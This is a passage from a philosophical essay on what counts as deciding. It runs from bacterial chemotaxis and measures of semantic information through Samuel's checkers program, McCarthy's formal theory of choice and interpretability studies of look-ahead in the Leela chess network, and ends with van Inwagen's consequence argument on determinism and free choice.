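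Adler found that glycerol, a good food, did not attract the cells, but Zhulin and colleagues later saw them swim towards it at similar concentrations. The cells' response to oxygen also depends on their using it. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes evidence that both kinds of mechanism operate in *E. coli*.

To show that metabolism alone could guide swimming, Egbert and colleagues simulated a cell with no separate sensors. The cell tumbled more often when its metabolism produced more of a certain chemical, so it stayed roughly in place where its metabolism was working well and swam on where it was not. Its movement responds directly to how well it is maintaining itself. Swimming towards a useless chemical is more like what a thermostat does, except that evolution rather than a designer set up the connection. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that they have not settled how to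 treat reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn the idea of self-maintenance into a measurement. Any two things that affect each other carry some information about each other. A rock's warm side, for example, shows where the sun has been. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information "semantic", or meaningful, if a system needs it to go on existing. They test for this in four steps:

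1. Choose a system, its surroundings and a length of time.
2. Let events run their course and measure the system's "viability", which is how far it still exists at the end.
3. Start again, but scramble the information by breaking the link between the system's state and its surroundings.
4. Subtract the viability with scrambled information from the original viability. The result is the value of the information.

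We can swap many rocks at random between many fields. After a year, about as many will have crumbled to dust as if we had left them alone, so for a rock the value of the information is close to zero.

For a bacterium, we have to scramble the measurements it makes as it swims. Suppose 90 of 100 cells normally reach food in time to survive. When we replace each cell's readings with readings from somewhere else, its runs lengthen at the wrong moments, and only 50 cells survive. If viability is the chance of being alive at the end, the value of the information is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Now take a mutant that detects food and swims away from it. If 10 in 100 survive normally and 50 survive with scrambled readings, the value is −0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome negative values because these values give a sense in which a system can be mistaken about the world.

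Their own calculations use a more general measure of viability, −S, where S is the entropy of the system's possible states. If the system is certain to be in one state, its viability is 0. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight states, S is log₂ 8 = 3 bits and its viability is −3. A living cell has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take, so its viability falls as it breaks down.

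The method can also separate useful information from useless information. In one model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five squares, knows which square contains food, and can eat food up to one square away. Knowing the exact square takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle squares, so it needs to know only whether the food is nearby, at the left end or at the right end. This takes about 1.37 bits, and the remaining 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

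If we scrambled a thermostat's readings, the room would be the wrong temperature, but the thermostat would last just as long. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Its measurements help keep the patient alive.

However, the scientist chooses how to measure viability, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. Suppose a cleaning robot returns to its charger whenever its battery runs low. If we scramble its information about where the charger is, its battery runs flat and it stops. By the measure based on entropy, little has changed, because a robot with a flat battery is about as orderly as one with a full battery. If viability means being able to move, the robot has lost all of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a viability measure at least applies to every physical system, whereas most goals apply only in particular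 situations. They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the degree that it has meaningful information.

### Choosing and the flow of heat

The physicist Carlo Rovelli starts from a different question, which is why agents affect only the future when the basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) traces this to the second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy tends to increase, as when heat flows from hot things to cold ones.

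In Rovelli's model, a hot body occasionally touches a cold one that consists of several parts. Each contact usually passes some heat to one part, which stays warmer than the others for a while, so an observer can see which part received the heat. If there are eight parts, the outcome provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of new information, and Rovelli argues that producing this information requires an increase in entropy. If the two bodies were at the same temperature, no such choice would be possible.

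Rovelli treats memory as the reverse of agency, with the world leaving a lasting mark on a system instead of the system leaving one on the world. Both require a temperature difference or some similar imbalance. *E. coli* seems to have both, since sugar changes the tags on its receptors and the cell then swims somewhere else.

The model shows what a choice physically requires, but its standard for choosing is very easy to meet. Rovelli counts the hot body as a system that chooses, even though it compares nothing and has nothing to gain or lose. A laptop also uses energy and gives off heat, so the requirement does not distinguish life from computing.

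Rovelli also holds that we call something an agent when we leave out some of the physical causes of what it does. A computer that controls a door is an "internal agent" because we could reconstruct its workings. A man deciding whether to open the door is an "independent agent" because his workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. On this classification, *E. coli* could change from an independent agent to an internal one as biologists learned more about its receptors, without any change in the cell.

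### Flames, storms and machines

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that persistence is too loose a test for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If maintaining itself were enough to make something an agent, a candle flame might qualify, since its heat vaporises the wax and the burning vapour produces more heat.

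The condition about regulated activity helps to exclude the flame, which does nothing to bring in more wax when the wax runs low. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test excludes the hurricane, because if we move hurricanes to other places with warm sea and cool air, they are about as strong an hour later. By contrast, a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to another forest.

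López-Díaz and Gershenson set a higher standard for agency. They distinguish a system that rebuilds itself from one that also pursues goals, and reserve "agency" for systems that adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. *E. coli* is a less obvious agent by this standard. It prolongs a run because the concentration of food has risen over the last few seconds, which usually works when the concentration changes smoothly. Whether this response counts as anticipation depends on how strictly the word is defined.

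The view need not exclude machines. Barandiaran and colleagues say that current robots get their identity and goals from designers and observers, but they regard life as sufficient but not necessary for agency. Other self-sustaining processes, such as habits or patterns of brain activity, might also qualify. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and applies them to systems that combine people and machines.

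Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) are more doubtful in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* They argue that organisms make their own components and have to look for food, whereas a machine's apparent agency reflects the people who built it. But a goal can't be disqualified just because it came from someone else. People bred sheepdogs to herd, and the dogs still do the herding. If a sheepdog is an agent and a robot is not, the reason must be that the dog maintains itself.

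### Whether having something at stake explains deciding

Biologists disagree about whether "agency" explains anything even in living things. In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne call it "a concept without a research program" and find no support for the claim that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain it. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that this would be a bold claim but says the two have "tilted at a broad target". Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that there is nothing "supra-materialistic" about her view.

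DiFrisco told the magazine that talk of an organism's decisions is a "convenient and compact way" of referring to a mechanism. That alone does not show that organisms make no decisions, because "the laptop is sorting names" is also a compact way of referring to a mechanism, and the laptop really is sorting them. DiFrisco's stronger point is that "agency" comes from human psychology, and that applying the word to bacteria suggests thoughts and intentions for which there is no evidence.

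The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes several concepts of agency, which Moss (2024) summarises in *Concepts of Agency*. The weakest requires only that an action have an internal cause, intermediate ones add norms, and the strongest requires a prior intention. Self-maintenance supports one of the intermediate concepts, which a system can meet without deliberating. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) raises this as an objection, calling agency as self-maintenance "far removed" from the deliberative kind involved in human decisions.

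Having something at stake also doesn't always go with making a decision. The kitten has a great deal at stake while its mother warms it, but it decides nothing. The diner choosing between fish and meat will survive either way. Scrambling what the diner knows about the menu would probably cause no loss of viability, so that knowledge would be meaningless by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that people also maintain habits and social identities, which have norms of their own. A diner who has given up meat has such a habit or identity to maintain, but the answer is less convincing for one who just feels like fish tonight.

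Unlike Yudkowsky's planner, the bacterium does not compare the results of different actions. It has a record of the last few seconds but no states that represent where another run or a tumble would take it. If we reversed the connection between its receptors and its flagella, it would swim away from food until it starved, because nothing in the receptor mechanism would correct the connection. The ordinary thermostat had the same fault when a cooler replaced its heater. Natural selection would remove such bacteria over generations, but it would not correct the individual cell.

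## A game program that compares moves

A program that plays checkers (draughts) should count as a decision-maker if any machine does, because, unlike the bacterium, it compares the results of different actions. Before each turn, it represents positions that its possible moves could lead to, scores them, and plays the move with the best prospects.

### Samuel's checkers program

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, however the selection comes about, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, it also includes the process of finding the possible courses of action, evaluating them and choosing one on that basis.

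Moor made the distinction to answer people who think computers decide only in the way a tossed coin does. His counterexample is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s. The program looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was. It could not search the whole game, because that would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

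The estimate was a weighted sum of features of the board. UT Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program* lists some of them, including the advantage in pieces, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and control of the centre. Suppose the program can make one of two moves, A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each feature's number below is the program's lead over the opponent, and the weights are invented.

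| Move | Reply | Pieces (weight 10) | Mobility (weight 1) | Centre (weight 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A | 2 | +1 | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +4 | +1 | 7 |

The highest score, 10, comes after move A, but the opponent would answer A with reply 2, which leaves the program with 3. The lowest score after B is 5, so the program plays B.

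Samuel's program also raised or lowered its own weights depending on whether it won or lost, although UT Austin notes that it is hard to tell which moves were responsible for a result. If the weight for the centre fell from 3 to 1 in our example, the worst score would be 5 after A and 3 after B, so the program would play A.

Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. This program differs in an important way from the thermostat, whose designer knew in advance that closing the switch would warm the room. Samuel could not have told the program which moves to make, because it came to play better than he did.

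Moor adds that the program beat a human champion. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that even an improved version could not outplay checkers masters, so the win was not typical. Moor says that the program would need a substantial record against varied opponents to prove its competence. But a weak player also makes decisions, and the program's process fits the broad sense whether or not it wins.

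Moor also thinks it does not matter that the program uses a formula. A person could choose moves with the same formula, only more slowly, and we would still say she was deciding.

### Consciousness and users

Some people object that deciding has to be conscious. Moor replies that we often decide what to eat or wear without knowing why, and that drivers in heavy traffic can make complex decisions while thinking about something else. The driving example is better, because someone who chooses a jacket without knowing why usually still knows that she chose it. But an experienced driver may brake out of habit without comparing braking with anything else, which would be a decision only in the narrow sense.

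All the examples also involve people, who are conscious even when some of their decisions are not. A critic could say that an unconscious decision still has to belong to a conscious being. Moor's examples don't refute this, but if a driver can weigh two lanes without being aware of it, the critic has to explain what the driver's awareness of other things contributes to the choice.

Another objection is that only the users decide, and the computer is their tool. Moor answers that this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Only one person at a time has the power to make presidential decisions in the United States, though many may have the ability. Voters give the president that power and in a sense use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can delegate power to a computer in the same way.

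This answer works well for Samuel's program. Someone who switches it on and copies its moves onto a board has decided to use it, but she has not decided between A and B and may not know why B is better. The objection is stronger about goals. If Samuel had reversed the sign of every score, the program would have looked for losing moves just as thoroughly.

### McCarthy's two formulas

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, turned the broad sense of deciding into a short formal theory. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) divides the mechanism that determines an action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action with the preferred consequences and carries it out.

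McCarthy writes the theory in situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions. In this language, Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if action a took place in situation s. For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, the theory consists of two formulas:

1. `Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)`
2. `Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2`

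Under Formula 1, the actor does whatever Choose picks. Under Formula 2, Choose picks a1 if the actor prefers the result of a1 to the result of a2, and otherwise picks a2.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers a situation in which he has more money. In his present situation, S0, action A1 would leave him with $2 million and action A2 with $1 million, so he prefers Result(A1, S0) to Result(A2, S0). Formula 2 then implies that he chooses A1, and formula 1 implies that he does it.

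The two formulas together determine what John will do. Result alone gives a future for each action without specifying which action he will take. McCarthy argues that a deterministic process can use a theory with several possible futures to select one. Yudkowsky's planner uses its collection of reachable states in much the same way. The futures do not have to describe the world completely or accurately. In the checkers example, each one was a position a couple of moves ahead and a rough score.

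McCarthy says that readers who object to calling this free will may call it imitation free will. His theory leaves out praise, blame and any awareness of having a choice. The dispute over free will in people is partly about whether a theory like his captures the ability to do otherwise. His theory describes deciding, in Moor's broad sense, more exactly than Moor does.

McCarthy's account is also easy to satisfy. He thinks John may be about the simplest possible case, and rejects Dennett's view that free will depends on complexity. A thermostat would satisfy both formulas if it stored two predictions, "on leads to 21 degrees" and "off leads to 19", and had a part that selected the action whose predicted temperature was closer to the set point. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say what more a decision needs, such as a richer set of options or a goal that matters to the system.

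### Six baffles and an ape

By McCarthy's standard, most animal behaviour involves no choice. An animal that blinks when something flies at its eye does not compare blinking with any alternative. It would be making a choice if, for example, it weighed the danger of pushing through a thorny bush against what it might gain on the other side. McCarthy doubted that even apes often make such comparisons, though Dennett told him of experiments suggesting that they sometimes do.

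He proposed an experiment to find out. An ape can move a lever to the left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. With only one baffle, the ape might learn which way to move the lever for each position, so McCarthy suggested using six. Each baffle has two positions, which gives 2⁶ = 64 settings. The experimenter would train the ape on 32 of these and then test it on the other 32. McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that an ape that succeeded without further trial and error could predict the bounces.

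An ape that only guessed would have about one chance in four billion of getting all 32 right. But an ape that got them all right might have found a shortcut. For instance, if the prize's final direction depended only on whether the number of baffles pointing left was even or odd, a clever ape could learn that rule without imagining any bounces. An experimenter would have to arrange the baffles so that no simple rule worked.

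McCarthy also suggested looking inside an animal's brain. He supposed that an area of a frog's brain responds differently to the taste of different flies. If this area became weakly active in the same way when the frog only saw a fly, we could interpret the activity as the frog imagining the taste. If a frog looking at two flies imagined each taste in turn and then chose consistently between them, McCarthy would accept that frogs compare consequences.

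### The same moves from a table

A typical tic-tac-toe program works out where its moves lead before choosing one. But there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with a cross, a nought or nothing, so a programmer could store the right move for every position in a table. When McCarthy wrote, Ken Thompson had already built tables of this sort for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. A tic-tac-toe program with such a table would play identically to the first program without comparing any moves. McCarthy concludes that whether a system has his kind of free will depends on its structure and not just on its behaviour.

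The table passes the test that Putnam's rock failed, because it would have given a different, good reply if the opponent had moved differently. So doing the right thing in every possible situation is not enough for a decision in the broad sense.

We could still detect a difference between the program that compares moves and the table by changing the game. Suppose a line of three now loses instead of winning. We can adapt the program by reversing its preference for such lines and leaving the rest as it is. To adapt the table, we have to work out the new entries elsewhere and replace the old ones one by one.

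Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, makes a similar point about arithmetic, although he denies that anyone really makes decisions. He describes two devices that output the product of two whole numbers. Given 4 × 7, one device adds up four sevens. The other has a grid of products and finds the number in row 4, column 7. Dietrich says that only the device that adds is a multiplier. The other computes how to look up an entry in a grid. Someone must already have worked out the products to fill in the grid, so building it requires a real multiplier.

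A grid for numbers up to 1,000 needs a million entries, while the adding procedure stays the same however large the numbers are. Dietrich calls this property productivity. He concedes that if the two devices handled exactly the same numbers, took the same time and gave off the same heat, and we could not open them, we could not resist saying that both multiplied. He considers this an extraordinary case and no reason to abandon the distinction.

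Most procedures contain small tables, so the distinction between procedures and tables is not sharp. A child who multiplies 47 by 38 on paper recalls 7 × 8 from memory, but she is still multiplying, because she combines stored products in a way that works for numbers she has never seen. Similarly, a chess program may take its first ten or so moves from a stored list and compare moves after that. It would be more accurate to say that this program starts deciding when it begins comparing moves than to say that it decides nothing.

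In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a far larger table that stores every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. Nobody could tell the machine from an intelligent person in an hour of typing, but Block argued that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who compiled the table.

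No one could build Block's machine. If the person had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, a conversation with 20 turns could go in 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ ways, and the earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the idea that the right behaviour is all there is to intelligence.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* argues that a lookup table is practical only in simple surroundings. In complex ones, it would need an entry for every combination of circumstances and goals, and it could handle an unfamiliar case only by crudely blending the nearest entries. The paper also cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to pursue distant goals in a complex environment must in effect contain an accurate model of that environment. A real machine's behaviour can therefore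 be good evidence of its structure, although the tic-tac-toe table shows that the two are different.

### Chess networks that play without search

McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program must compare the consequences of moves, because a lookup table for the full game would be far too large. When he wrote, all full chess programs did this explicitly, by searching through moves and replies. Neural networks have since become a harder test of the conjecture. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network by Ruoss and colleagues that plays without any such search. It has a grandmaster-level rating of 2750, but it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. This drop suggests that the network relies heavily on familiar patterns, since shuffling the pieces does not change how they move.

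A network of this kind could be an enormous collection of rules of thumb, or it could have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but they studied the network alone. The network has 15 layers, each of which updates a set of numbers for every square of the board. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every legal move.

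The study used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until two turns later. Three experiments supported this prediction.

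- They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its numbers for one square into a run on the original board. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of the third move, such as h4, typically did enough damage to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Even the most sensitive of the other squares, leaving aside the altered square and the square of the first move, would lower it only to about 37%.
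- They found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its type, was enough in over a tenth of the puzzles to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.
- They trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It found the right target square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random settings.

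This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and did not test whether the network compares two or more lines, which McCarthy's theory requires.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles, each with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, though they were fainter for more distant moves. He could not establish whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

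Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network down into simpler components, many of which respond to something a chess player would recognise, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two top-ranked moves, they listed the 100 components that affected it most. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. So the network appears to process rival moves in parallel, using mostly separate components.

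In one position, White could checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gave this move a probability of 29%. When Lin and colleagues altered the component for rook defence to respond as if a black rook defended h7, the probability fell to 9%. The board had not changed, so the fall came from a false representation of how Black could answer.

Leela's network sometimes computes the right move but does not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have made if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the network to put less weight on safety, it solved 72% of them.

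Leela's network also estimates the chance of winning from any position it receives. In 97% of the puzzles with a discarded solution, it rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move it had chosen. If we treat these estimates as its preferences, it violated McCarthy's second formula in those puzzles, because it did not choose the action with the preferred result. It may still have compared the moves, just as a nervous player may see that a sacrifice wins and still play safe.

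The network may fit a looser version of the theory, in which the actor prefers one action to another directly instead of preferring its result. McCarthy described this version but doubted it was useful, because he could not see what would make one action preferable apart from its result. Training partly explains what makes one move preferable in Leela's network. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the network learns to match the share of a full search that was spent on each move. The search compares the moves' results, and the network learns to reproduce the outcome of that comparison. Like Dietrich's grid, the network depends on work done elsewhere, but it has learned some of the steps for reaching the answers, while the grid holds only the answers.

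McCarthy's conjecture has held up fairly well. A strong chess program without an explicit search turned out to look ahead, and probably to compare some lines of play, though its habits sometimes override both.

### What comparing requires of a physical system

Samuel's program, Leela's network and a human player are made of different materials, which raises the question of what any physical system needs to compare actions. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) gives a very permissive answer, defining an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions with them. Modelling can be as simple as sorting incoming data into categories. At successive levels of complexity, agents gain models that affect one another, a record of their own past activity, and models of situations that have not happened.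 Samuel's program belongs at the last of these levels because it scores positions that never appear on the board.

The main physical requirement is that the system have at least two variable features that interact in an organised way. A particle with no internal variety could not store a structured record of anything. Barzegar and colleagues accept that even a single electron, which has both a position and a spin, might count in principle if it could use them to categorise its surroundings and this affected what it did next. They admit that this is counterintuitive.

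They also hold that the answer depends on how we describe the system. An atom, for example, may be an agent if we treat it as a collection of particles but not as a single unit. An electron that met their definition would still not compare actions, so the definition is a poor guide to which systems decide. Their scale is more useful than their threshold because it ranks the ability to model unrealised situations well above the ability to respond to actual ones.

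*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets a higher standard. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. The paper's example is a person who can walk to campus or take the bus. She values exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is 0.8, walking is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3 on average. She evaluates the bus the same way and takes whichever option scores higher.

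To do this, she has to use the same information about the weather twice, once for each option. An ordinary computer can copy information any number of times, so we rarely notice this step. The paper argues that a purely quantum system, meaning one so well isolated that it never settles into a definite everyday state, cannot copy information this way.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit can also be in a combination of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the sizes of a and b determine how likely a measurement is to give 0 or 1. Suppose a machine can copy both ordinary values, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must act on each part of a combination separately and add the results. From a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ it therefore produces

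a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.

But two real copies of the original would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

The two expressions match only if a or b is zero, meaning the bit was an ordinary 0 or 1. This is the no-cloning theorem. An agent could undo its calculation for the first action and reuse the original state for the second, but this would also erase the calculation's result.

The paper then supposes that the surroundings happen to supply as many identical copies as the agent wants. The agent can now try each action on a separate copy, but it has trouble picking the better action. Suppose it wants to turn a bit into 0 and can either leave the bit alone or flip it. The bit starts in a state that would give 0 with probability 3/4. Leaving it alone is better, since flipping it would reduce this probability to 1/4.

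The agent tries both actions on spare copies and uses the results to control what it does to the real bit. Because the results are themselves combinations of 0 and 1, so is the instruction they produce. It amounts to "leave alone" with probability 9/16, "flip" with probability 1/16, and a tie with probability 6/16. In a tie, the agent applies a blend of the two actions that gives 0 half the time. Its overall chance of success is

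9/16 × 3/4 + 1/16 × 1/4 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 0.625.

The agent would have done better to leave the bit alone without deliberating, which succeeds with probability 0.75. The paper proves that no quantum operation can select and apply the better action for every starting state.

Imperfect copies don't solve the agent's problem. The best general method makes two copies that each score 5/6 for how closely they match the original, where 1 is a perfect match and a random guess averages 1/2. Each copy's score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows, so an agent with many options would have to judge them all from poor copies.

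An agent can still copy states perfectly and choose the best action every time if it knows in advance that every state it meets will belong to a fixed set of clearly distinct alternatives, such as 0 and 1. Constant contact with their surroundings keeps large objects in such states, so the argument does not count against decisions by laptops or brains. It is a problem for theories that locate deliberation in isolated quantum states of the brain, and it implies that a quantum computer would need ordinary components to deliberate.

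The result also depends on what we require of an agent. The circuits the paper tested reached the target with an average score of about 2/3, which is better than chance, so someone might call that a poor decision rather than no decision. The paper requires an agent to select the single best action, which a quantum circuit that applies a mixture of actions does not do.

The argument provides a physical basis for the contrast between the tic-tac-toe programs. A system can apply one fixed operation to its input without copies, so a purely quantum system can do this perfectly, but evaluating several actions from the same information requires copies of that information. According to the paper, however, the difference between stored responses and modelling is a matter of degree in ordinary machines, because even a system with a model relies partly on similarities to past cases.

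## A person deciding in a deterministic world

The analogy's third claim is that the kind of deciding a program does when it compares moves is the kind people care about. Someone can agree that people compute and rocks do not, and that a person choosing dinner does much the same thing as the program, and still reject this claim, because the similarity might mean that people only compute rather than that programs decide.

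### Writing or watching football

Dietrich argues that if thinking is computing, as he believes, neither people nor computers make decisions. He takes deciding, in the ordinary sense, to mean "willfully selecting among alternatives".

His example is a choice between working on his paper and watching football. Football is relaxing and fun, but writing is fulfilling, and he owes the paper to himself, to people he has made promises to and to other researchers. He adds everything up and finds that his duties outweigh his desire for fun. On the ordinary view, as he describes it, he has not yet chosen, because seeing which option has the highest score does not force him to take it. He also has to exercise his will, and without this last step he would sit in front of his monitor and type nothing.

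Dietrich replaces the choice with a branching instruction, which makes a computer do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not:

- If duties outweigh the desire for fun, work on the paper.
- Otherwise, watch football.

Once the computer evaluates the condition as true, it automatically goes on to the next instruction. Dietrich thinks the same happens in him, which leaves nothing for a will to do.

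Dietrich also tries to explain why some choices feel like a struggle. Suppose duty scores 6 points and fun scores 5. The goal of watching football adds the instruction "if duty is ahead, lower its score and start again", while the goal of writing adds "if duty is behind, raise its score and start again". If each change is 2 points, duty alternates endlessly between 4 and 6. Dietrich imagines an emergency system that interrupts the loop after a million rounds and, in the worst cases, flips a coin. He suggests that a person might experience this as agonising over a decision and then exercising the will.

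He concludes, "Humans do not choose, they merely compute." But in the next sentence he writes that "we decide to do some things and not others" because of our initial state and the branching procedures we carry out. He also still distinguishes working on a paper from breathing, and he attributes the difference to the procedures involved.

His argument therefore removes only a separate step between evaluating the options and acting on the result, which is much less than his conclusion suggests. He still evaluates the options, comparing an evening of football with an evening of writing, and this is enough for a decision in Moor's broad sense. The branching instruction alone would not be enough, since a thermostat also follows one when it turns on the heating in a cold room.

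The best evidence for a separate act of will is that people sometimes judge one thing best and do another, like a smoker who resolves to quit and then lights a cigarette. Dietrich replies that someone who works on his paper cannot really have ranked duty below fun. This reply is too easy, because we could defend any ranking by inferring it from what the person did. A more convincing reply is that machines can have the same gap, as when Leela's chess network played one move although it rated the result of another more highly. Such a gap shows that more than one process affects the outcome, but the additional process can also be computation.

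Some philosophers told Dietrich that he had only given another argument for determinism. He replied that he wanted to explain how people think, and that if psychologists needed the will to do this, it could become a scientific concept like mass or the proton. However, determinism can threaten the idea that people make decisions even if nobody believes in a separate act of will.

### No choice about the past or the laws

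The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for this, the consequence argument. In a passage that *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes, he reasons that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so nothing that follows from them is up to us, including what we do now.

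Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out the formal version. We can apply it to a diner who orders the fish. Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before there were people, L the laws of nature, and Q the statement that the diner orders the fish. Writing N before a statement means that it is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Van Inwagen uses two rules:

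- Rule Alpha: if a statement is logically necessary, nobody has a choice about it.
- Rule Beta: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

For example, if nobody has a choice about a flood or about whether it will close the road, then nobody has a choice about the road being closed. The argument has seven steps.

1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, Q is true. This follows from determinism.
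2. Necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(if P, then if L, then Q), by Rule Alpha.
4. N(P), because the past is fixed.
5. N(if L, then Q), by Rule Beta from steps 3 and 4.
6. N(L), because the laws are fixed.
7. N(Q), by Rule Beta from steps 5 and 6.

So nobody, including the diner, has a choice about whether she orders the fish. Thomas McKay and David Johnson later found a counterexample to Rule Beta, and van Inwagen revised the argument in response.

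The consequence argument doesn't mention brains, so Q could just as well be the statement that a chess program captures a pawn. The argument would then imply that the program has no choice about its move. But the program still computed the move, because computing requires outputs to depend on inputs in the right way, not a choice about the output. Deciding may require such a choice. If deciding only means comparing options and acting on the result, the diner decides even if the argument is sound. If it also means that she could have ordered the meat, a defender of the analogy has to answer van Inwagen.

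Compatibilists believe that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. Cyr and Gilley describe two traditional ways of defending this view against the argument. Some compatibilists reject step 4 and say that the diner was able to order the meat, although the past would have been different if she had. Others reject step 6 and say that the laws would have been different. The first group denies that we must hold all of the past fixed when we ask what she is able to do, and the second denies that we must hold all of the laws fixed. Neither group believes that she can change the past or break a law. Cyr and Gilley think that both replies have a drawback, since what has already happened does seem to limit what we can do now. A third group can accept the whole argument and say that people are responsible for what they do even if they could not have done anything else.

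### Why control needs laws

In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky suggests that people picture "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future, so that if physics determines something, I don't. He compares this to asking whether a hand picks something up or only the fingers, thumb and palm do. The diner's weighing of fish against meat is part of what physics does, so she still makes the decision even though physics determines it.

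He calls his position "requiredism" because he thinks choice and control require determinism, at least in the parts of the world a person controls. If the diner wants fish, she has to be able to say "fish", the waiter has to hear "fish" and the kitchen has to send it out. She would have less control if any of these links were random. Van Inwagen discusses an older version of this idea, which he calls the *Mind* argument because it often appeared in the journal *Mind*. According to *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, its proponents argue that nobody controls an act that happens by chance, so free will requires determinism.

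Saying that control requires determinism is a little strong, because control needs only reliable links, and a waiter who hears orders correctly 999 times in 1,000 is reliable enough. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had not considered whether people might be machines that use real randomness.

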